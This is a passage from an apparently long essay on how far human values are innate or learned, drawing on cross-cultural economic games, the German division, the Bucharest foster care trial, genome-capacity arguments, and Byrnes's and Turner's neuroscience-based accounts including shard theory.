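2. The acts that children see adults praise or punish are compatible with many different rules, and adults seldom explain which one they mean.
3. Children without any guidance would therefore often settle on different rules, but in fact they arrive at similar ones.
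4. So children must have built-in guidance that is specifically about morality.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues dispute the last step. They accept that children need some guidance, but think that ordinary statistical reasoning can provide much of it. Suppose a child has to work out which of two rules about litter applies. The narrow rule forbids people to drop litter, and the broad rule also forbids them to leave other people's litter on the ground. There are four common ways to break the narrow rule, and the broad rule covers those four and six more.

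If the broad rule were in force and adults scolded people for all ten offences equally often, only 40% of scoldings would be for dropping litter. The chance that five scoldings in a row would all be for dropping it would be:

0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01

Under the narrow rule, that chance is 1. Seeing five such scoldings therefore gives a child evidence favouring the narrow rule by about 98 to 1, although nobody has said that leaving litter is allowed. Nichols and colleagues also found, in records of parents talking to young children, that nearly all the corrections were about what someone had done rather than what someone had allowed to happen. Children could learn from this that causing harm is usually worse than allowing it, another distinction that nativists have called innate.

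This works only if the scoldings are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. If parents disapprove of leaving litter on the ground but seldom notice it, the child will learn too narrow a rule. The child must also be able to think of both rules, which requires some idea of the difference between doing something and letting it happen. Nichols's learner is therefore not a blank slate, but what it starts with could be useful for learning about many things besides morality. That is enough to block Mikhail's conclusion in cases like this one, though it does not prove that children learn this way. Mikhail's supporters can also point to moral rules common to many societies.

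Nichols's calculation explains how a child could discover a rule, but not why the child would care about it. People can learn the rules of chess without caring whether anyone breaks them. A scolding affects a child partly because the child already dislikes angry voices and wants comfort. These reactions are part of the training signal.

### What newborns bring to social life

There is much better evidence that babies are born with an interest in people. Geraci and colleagues list earlier studies in which newborns looked longer at faces than at scrambled faces, longer at eyes that met theirs than at eyes that looked away, and longer at the movements of living things than at scrambled versions of those movements. Newborns also became more distressed when they heard another newborn cry than when they heard a recording of themselves crying. Even newly hatched chicks that had never seen anything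 before were more likely to approach two moving hen-like figures that faced each other than two that stood back to back.

Newborns' interest in faces is an innate drive, meaning a genetically built source of motivation. It is not a moral value, since a swindler needs to watch faces at least as closely as a nurse does, but it affects values indirectly by keeping babies' attention on the people they will learn from. It is still unclear whether babies also favour kindness before they have learned anything about it. The largest study found no such preference, and the babies in the newborn study may have been responding to matching movement rather than kindness.

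## How far can culture and upbringing change what people value?

Newborns are already interested in people, who then spend years teaching them what matters. Claim (c), that a change of environment can produce almost any values, depends on how much this teaching can change what children come to value. Researchers can't randomly assign babies to societies, so most of the evidence comes from comparing existing societies or from political upheavals such as the division of Germany.

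### The same game in 15 societies

In the *ultimatum game*, one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another. If the second player accepts, each keeps their share, and otherwise neither gets anything. University students most often offer half, offer 40–45% on average, and reject offers of 20% about half the time. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any offer, and the first, expecting this, would offer almost nothing.

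Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo played so similarly that the results might have reflected human nature. But in 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried the game with the Machiguenga, who clear and plant gardens in the Peruvian Amazon. Most of them offered 15% or 25%, and the other players accepted all but one offer. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, then compared 15 small-scale societies, using 564 pairs of players and stakes of at least a day's wages. Here are six of the societies:

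| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20 (invented by the researcher) |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |

People tended to offer more in societies where they often bought, sold or worked for wages and their living depended on cooperating with people outside the family. Machiguenga families can support themselves almost alone, whereas the whale hunters of Lamalera need large crews. A player's own sex, age, schooling and relative wealth did not predict offers once the researchers accounted for differences between the groups. The Au turned down offers of more than half about as often as low ones, perhaps because accepting a large gift in their part of New Guinea puts a person in the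 giver's debt.

Genes probably don't explain much of this variation. Hadza in a large camp offered 40% on average, while those in small camps offered 27%, although they are one people. Differences in method probably don't explain it either, because Henrich used the same procedure with the Machiguenga and with students in Los Angeles, who offered 48%.

It is less clear that the offers reveal values, because a player may offer 40% out of fairness or out of fear that the other player will refuse a smaller offer. Three of the societies also played a *dictator game*, in which the second player cannot refuse. The Hadza gave 20% in this game, compared with 33% in the first, the Orma of Kenya gave 31% compared with 44%, and the Tsimane of Bolivia gave 32% compared with 37%. Some of the generosity in the first game was therefore probably caution, but people in all three societies still gave money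 when the other player could not refuse.

No society came close to pure selfishness, and players within each society also differed widely. The society a player came from accounted for only about 12% of the variance in offers. A share that small can still reflect a sizeable difference between averages. With two equally large societies whose averages were *d* standard deviations apart (a standard deviation is the square root of the variance), the share of variance between them would be:

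share between societies = (d / 2)²

For a share of 0.12, *d* is about 0.7. If offers followed a bell curve, a typical member of the more generous society would make a higher offer than about 77% of people in the other.

### East and West Germans

From 1945 to 1990, Germans with a common language and history lived under two opposed economic systems. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, used surveys taken after reunification to measure the effect. East Germans were more likely to say that the state, rather than private companies or individuals, should provide financial security for people such as the old, the sick and the unemployed. The difference was greatest among older people, who had spent longer under communism. It was shrinking, and the economists estimated that it would disappear in one or two generations.

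The earlier estimate of how long East and West German opinions would take to converge now looks too short. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, by Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar, added survey answers from 2017. In 1997, East Germans had been 15–18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to favour a role for the state on each of five questions. The differences narrowed quickly until 2002 and then much more slowly. At the later pace, opinions about the unemployed would converge by 2025, but opinions about the sick would take 98 years from 2017 and opinions about people who need care would take 208. Projections this long mainly show that convergence had almost stopped.

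The division of Germany was an imperfect experiment because the two regions already differed before the war, and many people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar reply that the difference in opinions grows with time spent under communism. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because many of those who left belonged to the older generations, so the older people who stayed may have been unusually friendly to the state. East Germans who answered the survey repeatedly provide better evidence. Between 1997 and 2002, they moved towards western opinions on three of the five questions, and neither migration nor genes can explain that change.

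High unemployment in the East accounts for some of the difference, since allowing for it reduced the estimated effect of having lived there by roughly a quarter to a third. The opinions are also narrower than values, because an East German might care about security no more than a West German does but trust the state more to provide it. The two populations' opinions always overlapped. In 2017, for example, 48% of East Germans and 35% of West Germans thought supporting families was mainly the state's job.

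Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar also studied about 870 people born in the 1990s, who had never lived in a divided Germany. Those with a parent from the East were more likely to favour state support for families and, less certainly, for the old. Being born in the East themselves made no detectable difference. Their parents' origin had no clear effect on their answers to the other three questions, so this is modest evidence that parents pass on political attitudes.

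### Children who left institutions

Communist Romania left tens of thousands of children in state institutions, where they had food and shelter but very little attention. In 2001 researchers began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project with 136 of these children, aged between 6 and 31 months. They drew slips of paper from a hat to decide which half would go to foster families and which half would stay in ordinary care. The project recruited, paid and supported the foster families. Romania had hardly any foster care at the time, and the researchers did not keep any child in an institution for the sake of the study.

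*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* combines the results up to age 18. The table gives the effect of foster care in standard deviations. For symptoms, a negative number is an improvement.

| Outcome | Effect of foster care | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | +0.39 | Yes |
| Physical growth | +0.28 | Yes |
| Failure to seek comfort from a caregiver | −0.61 | Yes |
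| Overfamiliarity with strangers | −0.35 | Yes |
| Anxiety and low mood | −0.22 | Yes |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | −0.15 | No |
| Attention deficit and hyperactivity (ADHD) | −0.05 | No |
| One measure of brain activity | +0.06 | No |

The effect on aggression and rule-breaking appeared only in adolescence. Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019) add in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* that foster care did little to improve most *executive functions*, the abilities people use to plan and control their actions. But even children without a family seemed to recognise faces and emotions normally.

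The age at which children joined a family mattered for some outcomes. Children did better at language if they moved by 15 months, and formed more secure attachments if they moved by 24 months. Those who moved before 24 months also had higher IQs at four and a half than those who moved later, but this difference had gone by age eight. The advantage of foster care itself lasted, and the fostered group was still about nine IQ points ahead in early adulthood.

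These figures probably understate how much a family helps a child. By age 18, all but 13 of the children in the comparison group had also moved into families, and more than half of the foster children had left their original foster home. On the other hand, foster parents reported many of the symptoms and may have described their children too favorably.

Romanian children adopted by British families have had similar difficulties. Nelson and colleagues report that nearly all those with lasting problems were over six months old at adoption. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* links greater improvement to psychological treatment and extra help at school, even after allowing for time spent in an institution. Since nobody assigned that help at random, it may not have caused all of the improvement.

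The Bucharest trial is the best experiment on human upbringing, but it was not designed to measure values. The result most relevant to values is also the largest effect it found, which is that foster care made children more likely to turn to a particular person for comfort. This could affect values later, because a child who takes no comfort in anyone has less reason to care about other people's approval. But an experience can be necessary for normal development without determining which values a person develops. To support claim (c), researchers would have to show that different kinds of adequate upbringing can lead to very different values.

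### Attempts to make a new kind of person

Some governments and communities have deliberately tried to change what people value. In the 1920s Leon Trotsky predicted that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. Soviet schools and youth organisations taught children to put the group before themselves and to correct one another's behaviour.

In the 1960s, the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner found some sign that Soviet upbringing had succeeded in shaping children's values. He asked American and Soviet 12-year-olds what they would do if friends urged them to misbehave, for example by cheating in a test. The Soviet children were much less willing to join in. When the children thought their classmates would see their answers, the Americans became more willing to misbehave and the Soviets became less willing. But children who expect their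 classmates to report them may give the approved answer whatever they value.

Adults' attitudes at the end of the Soviet period were less distinctive. In May 1990 the economists Robert Shiller, Maxim Boycko and Vladimir Korobov asked people in Moscow and New York the same questions by telephone. Muscovites were cooler towards business, but the two groups had broadly similar views on fairness, inequality and whether people need incentives to work. Seventy years of official teaching had not removed the idea that extra work deserves extra pay. By then, though, the Soviet leadership was promoting market reforms, and people in Moscow may not have been typical of the country.

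The founders of the kibbutzim, collective farming communities in what became Israel, shared property and, in most communities, had children sleep in a children's house and see their parents for a few hours a day. The psychologist Abraham Sagi and his colleagues reported in 1994 that 48% of infants who slept in a children's house were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80% of kibbutz infants who slept at home. Parents increasingly wanted their children back at night, and by the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had given up communal sleeping. Most kibbutzim later introduced differences in pay.

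The kibbutz founders also hoped to end the division between men's and women's work, but many women of the next generation worked in nurseries, schools and kitchens and wanted more time with their families. The anthropologist Melford Spiro had expected culture to explain such preferences, but came to think they were partly inborn. The kibbutz was not a clean test of this, because men of the founding generation had seldom worked in the nursery, so children had grown up watching women do that work.

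Bradley Ruffle and Richard Sosis (2006) had members of kibbutzim (Israeli communal settlements) and city residents play a cooperation game with anonymous partners. Kibbutz members cooperated more with one another than with city residents, and they treated city residents no better than city residents treated each other. Ruffle and Sosis attributed most of the kibbutz members' cooperativeness to the kind of people who chose to live on a kibbutz rather than to what the kibbutz had taught them.

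These cases are evidence against the strongest form of claim (c), but they do not disprove it. The planners could control schools and dormitories much more easily than what parents said at home, and the failure of one method does not mean that every method would fail.

### What different cultures have in common

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found that people in different countries agree more than they disagree about which values matter most. They analysed three sets of surveys, the largest of which covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with independence, close relationships and competence as highly important. Only conformity varied as one would expect if each culture taught its members a shared view. Fischer and Schwartz conclude that the results refute strong claims that culture determines values.

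Comparisons like this can understate the effect of culture, because people who misread a question or answer carelessly add to the variation within countries but not, on average, to the variation between them. In the ultimatum game, if a third of the variance within societies were noise, removing it would raise the share of variance between societies from 12% to about 17%.

Culture matters more for some values than for others. In survey answers from 147,260 people in 88 countries, religious values and views on sexuality and outsiders varied considerably between cultures, and economic values varied less. Twin studies similarly suggest that the home matters most for religion.

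Differences in values between countries can also change within a lifetime. *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, used surveys from 76 countries to show that their values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022, especially on tolerance and self-expression. Rich Western countries moved furthest from the rest. Genes cannot have changed enough in 41 years to cause this.

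Anthropologists have looked for common moral rules as well as common priorities. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, started from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

- helping family
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
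- dividing disputed goods
- respecting what others already possess

Curry and colleagues searched written accounts of 60 societies for seven cooperative behaviours: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property. Where the accounts recorded a moral judgement, people almost always regarded these behaviours as good. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and they were equally common in every region of the world.

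Societies rank these rules differently, as ScienceAlert's *These 7 rules form a universal moral code shared by every culture* notes, and they can also differ on who belongs to the group. The Greeks Locke describes could approve of helping family and still leave an unwanted baby to die, if they did not yet count the baby as family. A universal rule also doesn't have to be inborn. All societies have to divide food and settle quarrels, so they might discover the same solutions separately. Curry and colleagues describe the solutions as both biological and cultural.

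### How children complete a language

Nativists agree that children learn their culture, but argue that they do so through evolved rules, which make some customs easier to learn than others and can even improve on what children hear.

Their favourite example is the growth of creole languages. When adults who share no language have to work together, they often develop a *pidgin*, a makeshift speech with few grammatical words and no settled word order. Children who grow up with a pidgin can turn it into a *creole*, a full language with consistent grammar. The linguist Derek Bickerton studied this in Hawaii, where plantations had brought together workers from Asia and Europe. He argued that the children's grammar must have come from an inborn programme, because their parents' pidgin lacked it and creoles elsewhere had similar grammar.

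Many linguists disagree. Children in Hawaii also heard their parents' native languages and could have borrowed grammar from them. In some places, including Papua New Guinea, adults did much to expand a pidgin before many children spoke it as a first language.

Deaf children in Nicaragua provide a cleaner case. Before the late 1970s, most of them lived apart from one another and used home-made gestures with their families. When new schools brought them together, they began to create a common sign language. Ann Senghas and her colleagues (2004) asked signers to describe a cartoon character rolling down a hill. The first pupils tended to show the rolling and the descent in a single movement, as hearing people do when they gesture. Pupils who joined later as young children more often made separate signs for rolling and descending, which they could combine with other signs. They had learned the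 language from the older pupils but made it more systematic, much as the young zebra finches improved their tutors' songs.

The Nicaraguan children already tended to break events into parts and recombine them, but they needed one another to make a language. A similar process could affect values if children readily pick up a custom of sharing food with friends but resist one of sharing it only with enemies. This is still an analogy, and to test it as thoroughly as the language case, researchers would need a community of children with no settled moral customs to copy.

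### Can culture create new motives?

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich argues that people copy those who seem skilled or respected, often without knowing why a practice works. Useful practices then accumulate over generations, and groups whose norms help them cooperate tend to grow or attract imitators. This process, called *cultural evolution*, can produce customs that no individual planned.

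Cultural evolution can change what people enjoy as well as what they do. Chilli causes a burning pain, and most mammals avoid it, but children in many countries learn to love it by eating with people who do. In *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020), Henrich applies the idea to morality, arguing that the medieval Church's bans on marriage between cousins broke up Europe's large kin groups, and that people who could no longer depend on relatives gradually became more individualistic and more willing to trust strangers. Regions that spent longer under the Church tend to show these traits today, but they also differ in many other ways, and a process that took centuries is hard to test.

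The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She argues that people learn some of their ways of learning, including imitation and understanding other minds, from their culture, much as they learn to read. Henrich, by contrast, thinks generations of life under social rules have changed human genes, so that children now naturally look for norms and care about them. Heyes thinks more general kinds of learning, together with other people's approval and disapproval, may be enough to explain why children do this. If she is right, children's ability to pick up norms should depend heavily on how adults teach them, whereas Henrich's account predicts that it will develop in much the same way almost everywhere.

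Neither of them believes in a blank slate. Heyes accepts that human babies are born unusually attentive to faces and voices and unusually tolerant of company. A nativist could therefore reply that culture only redirects existing motives. A monk who gives up sex and property may still be seeking approval, belonging or safety after death. But if he keeps his vows for 50 years, even in private and despite great hardship, then celibacy and poverty are lasting priorities that guide his choices, and he would not have had them without his religion. In this sense, culture can create new values, even if it has to build them from motives everyone is born with.

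### Why families seem to matter less than cultures

Most twin studies compare families within one society, so they don't measure the effects of the language, laws, schools and entertainment that those families share. Their usual finding that the home has little effect is therefore consistent with the evidence that cultures affect values.

Suppose two societies each have a variance of 100 in how highly people value obedience. Within each society, genes account for 40 of this, the shared environment for 5 and the non-shared environment for 55. Suppose also that, for purely cultural reasons, the average score is 20 points higher in one society than in the other. If researchers study equal numbers of twins from both, each society's average is 10 points from the overall mean, which adds 10² = 100 to the variance. Twins grow up in the same society, so the twin formulas count all of this as shared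 environment:

| | Twins from one society | Twins from both societies |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 40% | 20% |
| Shared environment | 5% | 52.5% |
| Non-shared environment | 55% | 27.5% |

Parents have the same influence in both columns. The shared environment looks ten times as important in the second because it also includes the difference between the societies.

Children also learn their culture from many people besides their parents. The psychologist Judith Rich Harris pointed out that immigrants' children usually end up with their friends' accent rather than their parents', and she thought that much of personality developed in the same way. Moving to another country might therefore change a child's values more than moving to another family on the same street. But parents can still pass on some of the values of the country they left, as the young Germans with parents from the East suggest.

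## How could genes build a value into a brain that learns?

If culture builds new values out of motives that everyone is born with, genes must put those motives into the brain. But genes only specify which molecules to make and when, and it is hard to see how that could make anyone love their family or dread death. Researchers disagree about how much of a value genes can build directly and how much the brain has to learn.

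### Too little DNA for a wiring diagram

DNA is a string of four kinds of chemical letter, so each letter carries 2 bits of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters:

3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

The human genome can hold roughly as much information as an old compact disc, as *Lost in translation* notes. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) compares this with what a full wiring diagram of the brain would need. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with more than 1,000 synapses (connections to other neurons), or about 10¹⁴ in total. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing every connection would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

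The small worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, few enough for its genome to list easily. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

Zador concludes that the genes of larger animals specify compact rules for wiring the brain. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" could wire a grid of any size. Real wiring rules must be much richer, because spiders are born ready to hunt, and young deer mice dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug even when another species raises them. Rules can also prepare an animal to learn. Rat pups have a built-in ability to learn maps of the places they explore. When they first explore an open space outside the nest, their brains immediately begin to form a map of it, with particular cells that become active in particular places.

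The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, but that doesn't mean the brain must learn nearly everything. A short rule can produce a very large structure, and a drive may not need much information. If each of 1,000 innate drives took 10,000 bits to specify, together they would take up 10 million bits, less than 0.2% of the genome's capacity. The genome therefore has room for many built-in motives.

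### A small genome for an artificial network

Zador calls the gap between the genome and the brain the *genomic bottleneck*. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, 2024) tested whether a small set of rules could produce a network that is good at something before it learns. A large artificial neural network, which stands for the brain, performs a task. A much smaller one, which stands for the genome, generates the large network's weights.

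Each neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and calculates how strongly they should connect. Training goes in rounds:

1. The large network practises its task for a short time, which changes its weights.
2. The small network learns to reproduce those weights as well as it can.
3. The small network generates a new large network, which begins the next round.

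The small network can't store every weight in the large one, so it has to capture patterns in them. In a test of recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small one had 1,973. The large network it produced recognised 94% of digits before any further training, compared with about 10% for a random network and 98% for a fully trained one. When the small network had only 613 numbers, the large one still recognised 79%. In two video games, the team compressed the large network up to about 3,500 times and it still played well from the start.

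Compression also seemed to remove some strange behaviors. Networks that learned to control a simulated cheetah often moved it forward in odd ways, such as sliding it along on its back. Networks generated by a small genome made it run normally from the first attempt, and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. A follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), found that generated weights kept a simple structure even in the most recently added parts of the network.

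The method did not always help. A genome trained on digits made a network slightly slower at learning to recognise clothes. With photographs, the generated networks started at a higher level but then improved no faster than random networks would from the same level. Shuvaev and colleagues also acknowledge that in their model, unlike in evolution, what the large network learns in its lifetime feeds back into the genome. Even a 3,500-fold compression is far short of the 600,000-fold that a human brain would need.

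The experiment shows that a few rules can build specific abilities into a network. It is weaker evidence about values, because the researchers supplied the goals. The cheetah network could run before any training, but nothing in the experiment gave it a drive to run.

### One part that learns and one that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks it is a mistake to ask how much "the brain" learns, because different parts of it work differently. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised January 2026), he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume *learns from scratch*. At first, the signals from this part are no more useful to the animal than random signals, and they become useful only through learning. It consists mainly of the cortex, which handles most perception and thought, together with the striatum and the cerebellum.

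The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth, and Byrnes calls it the steering subsystem. It produces reflexes and supplies innate drives such as hunger and pain, which serve as the training signal for the part that learns. It also has its own simple senses. For instance, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to a circuit that makes the mouse run away.

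This could explain why animals with similar brains want different things. According to Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay on Byrnes's theory, the learning parts of squirrel and human brains have much the same structure. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another because their steering circuits reward different things.

Byrnes offers several kinds of evidence that the cortex learns from scratch:

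- A 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph argues that the cortex does not control a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond.
- The cortex looks fairly similar throughout, although different areas handle vision, language and movement. A single learning method that receives different inputs could explain this.
- Some fine wiring seems to be random. Genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a brain region used for learning, and other parts of the brain can make use of random connections only by learning what their signals mean.

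The first point is the most direct, but it concerns movement, and a cortex that doesn't yet control the limbs might still contain built-in knowledge. The second depends on how much the differences between cortical areas matter, which neuroscientists dispute. Byrnes says he is confident mostly because assuming the theory has let him explain so many facts about psychology. This should persuade other people less, because a flexible theory can explain a lot even if it is wrong. Nativists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the theory.

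The claim that genes build elaborate drives into the steering circuits has better support. Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified cells in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive a lonely mouse to seek company. The gene that affects nest building in deer mice and oldfield mice also acts in the hypothalamus. The number of cell types doesn't prove that there are many drives, but the experiments on isolation and nest building link particular cells and genes to particular social behaviours.

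### Why learning from scratch is not the blank slate

Byrnes rejects the comparison between a cortex that learns from scratch and Locke's white paper. Genes would still give the cortex inductive biases by determining its learning rules, its large-scale layout and how quickly each area learns at each age. They would also build the steering circuits, which produce unlearned behaviour.

A brain can also learn from scratch without learning from other people or the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but cannot produce one. The bird could learn to sing well by trying out sounds, without ever hearing another bird, because its genes would supply the standard for a good song.

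Experience can change the steering circuits too, though in narrower ways. Rats that repeatedly run dangerously short of salt develop a lasting, stronger appetite for it, and mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive. Byrnes compares these changes to turning a single dial, whereas the cortex can learn an enormous variety of things.

This theory contradicts the blank-slate claim, since newborns would have both behaviour and motives of their own. But it is close to Locke's own view that people are born with likes and dislikes but without ideas. The theory also makes claim (c) less plausible, because an upbringing could create only values that some combination of drives and experience would support.

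### The problem of finding "death" in a brain

If the cortex learns its concepts, genes face a problem that Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, described in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose it would help people survive if genes made them afraid of death. Turner's argument that genes cannot do this directly goes roughly as follows:

1. People learn the concept of death. They are not born with it.
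2. The cortex starts with more or less random fine wiring, so the neurons that come to represent death differ from one person to another.
3. To make the thought of death frightening, a built-in circuit would have to detect when those neurons are active.
4. Genes cannot specify a connection to neurons whose location and activity nobody could predict.
5. So genes cannot build a circuit that responds to the thought of death with fear.

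The same would apply to thoughts about family, status or cheating on a partner. Turner infers that genes cannot hard-code many human values, and that these values must develop from simpler circuits. Genes *can* connect a circuit to the eyes, for example, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eyes are in predictable places. Such a circuit could release a reward whenever a baby's face comes into view.

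Genes could make people care about others by putting a detector in a fixed part of the cortex, provided the concept of a person always forms in roughly that place. Turner argues that it doesn't, because people born blind use their brains very differently and presumably have the concept somewhere else. If caring about others depended on such a detector, people born blind wouldn't care about others, but they care as much as anyone does.

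The third step is the weakest, because a built-in circuit might not need a ready-made connection to the right neurons if the brain can learn one.

### How a child could come to love its grandmother

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes explains how a crude innate detector could attach a feeling to a learned concept. His main example is a fear of spiders, but he thinks the same mechanism underlies affection. Here is how it might work for a baby whose grandmother visits every week.

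A baby's brainstem contains simple detectors for faces and human voices. They respond to rough patterns, so a doll might also set them off. When the baby's grandmother leans over the cot, the detectors trigger a built-in reaction that includes attention and pleasure. Meanwhile, the cortex is learning what tends to go together, and it gradually forms a concept of the grandmother from her face, footsteps, perfume and eventually her name.

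A third set of neurons, probably in and around the striatum, learns to predict the built-in reaction from whatever is active in the cortex. In its simplest form, the learning rule would be:

new prediction = old prediction + 0.2 × (reaction − old prediction)

Suppose the full reaction is 1 and the prediction starts at 0. The reaction predicted from the concept of grandmother is 0.2 after one visit, 0.36 after two, and about 0.89 after ten. The prediction can then trigger the reaction by itself, so the child feels pleasure on hearing that grandmother is coming, even with no face or voice for the brainstem to detect.

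The learning rule attaches pleasure to the neurons that represent grandmother because they are active when the detectors respond, so genes don't have to specify where those neurons will be. This works only if the baby is thinking about grandmother at that moment. Byrnes suggests that the detectors also draw attention to whatever triggered them, so that the pleasure becomes attached to the right thing.

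In computer models, simple detectors can start a chain of learning like this. Asterisk describes one model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), which begins with a detector for one object making another move. Hands often do the moving, so the model uses the detector to learn what hands look like. It then learns to detect where people are looking, on the assumption that eyes tend to follow hands. Knowing where someone is looking can help a child learn by imitation.

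A child may enjoy his grandmother's company without caring whether she is happy. Byrnes offers a more speculative explanation of how that caring could arise. He proposes that when the brain registers another person, it briefly pays less attention to its own body, so any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is probably the other person's. A steering circuit could then make it pleasant to think that someone we like is pleased, and perhaps also that someone we hate is suffering. Byrnes says he is very confident about the detectors and predictors but much less confident about these social drives. Nobody has yet found the whole mechanism in a human brain.

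### Could genes identify a concept by examples?

One critic of Turner argues that genes could single out a concept by giving the brain a few rough examples of it. For a tree, the genome could in principle encode some crude tree-like patterns, and the grown brain could find the neurons that respond to them most. The genome could describe death as whatever tends to follow serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. The description would only have to be accurate enough to pick out the right neurons.

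Turner's allies reply that ideas such as illness and being unable to act are also learned, so they would be just as hard for genes to locate. They also point out that children often have to be told that death is bad and not just a long sleep. A person who loves her children and enjoys her work will want to avoid death once she understands that it would end both, even if her genes encode nothing about death.

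The two sides are closer than they seem, because Byrnes's face detector in effect supplies the brain with examples of people, and the predictor finds the concept that fits them. They still disagree about which concepts have a sight, sound or bodily feeling recognisable enough to start this process. People have faces and voices, and spiders move in a distinctive way. It is harder to think of a simple signal for cheating or for being a respected scientist, so feelings about these probably develop from other feelings.

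A later reviewer of Turner's post objected that bodily reactions could extend the process a long way. Thinking about a dangerous man with a weapon sets off the old circuits for fear, so the newer parts of the brain learn to connect such thoughts with those reactions and to plan ways of avoiding them. Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this process gives genes access to abstract concepts. Turner's estimate of the chance that genes can directly access several interesting mental events fell to 3% in August 2022, but had risen to 30% by October 2024 because of *gradient routing*, a method of training artificial networks to store chosen kinds of knowledge in chosen places. If brains can do something similar, the locations of concepts may be more predictable than the second premise assumes.

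### Shard theory

Turner and the computer scientist Quintin Pope later proposed *shard theory*, an account of how simple rewards could produce complicated values. A *shard* is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations because of what has been rewarding in similar situations before.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. After many such moments, the person has a friendship shard, which favours plans that involve seeing friends and competes with other shards that favour, say, finishing work or going to bed.

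Supporters of shard theory think it explains why people do not simply seek as much pleasure as possible. Many people know that an electrode in the right part of the brain might feel better than anything else in life, but few want one. In the supporters' view, reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it without necessarily becoming a goal itself. A person who already cares about friends and children will therefore judge the electrode by what it would do to those relationships, and turn it down. But people also drink, take drugs and play video games late into the night, so supporters have to explain why people so often fail to resist these pleasures.

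Shards are more like desires than lasting priorities. Byrnes has complained that Pope and Turner use "values" for what he would call desires, such as a liking for a certain river or brand of chocolate. Nobody thinks there is a gene for each of these. For shard theory to explain a lasting priority such as loyalty, many separate shards must support the same kind of choice in very different situations. A child rewarded for standing by a sister, a friend and a teammate might learn to value loyalty in general, or might learn only three separate habits. The theory allows for generalisation but does not yet predict when it will happen.

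### Miller's objection

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that shard theory is a version of the blank slate. Shard theorists accept a few innate rewards, as the behaviourists did, and Miller thinks both groups leave too much to learning. His main evidence is that political, religious and moral values are all partly heritable in twin studies, while the family home usually explains much less of the variation than genes do. He also argued that if genes could not specify a complicated value, they could not specify a spine or a retina either. Natural selection keeps whichever genetic variants build something better, so genes don't need to locate the finished product.

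The comparison with a retina misses Turner's point. A retina grows in much the same place and form in everyone, whereas a concept such as death depends on what a person learns. Evolution can favour people who fear death, but their genes must still produce that fear through some mechanism, and Turner's argument is about which mechanisms are possible.

Turner replied that skill at mathematics, like values, is heritable, even though our ancestors did no algebra, so evolution could not have stored it in the genome. Genes might instead change how quickly certain areas of the brain learn, or how their neurons first connect. Heritable differences in values could arise this way too. Byrnes adds that people can inherit different drives. A woman with a certain mixture of drives might find arguments for strong authority appealing when she first hears them as an adult, even though nothing in her genes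 refers to politics.

Miller also thought shard theory implied that heritability should fall as people gain experience, but it rises for many traits. Byrnes's example shows why it could rise, since adults have had more time to find the ideas and company that suit them. Heritability doesn't rise for personality, though, so this evidence doesn't clearly favour either side.

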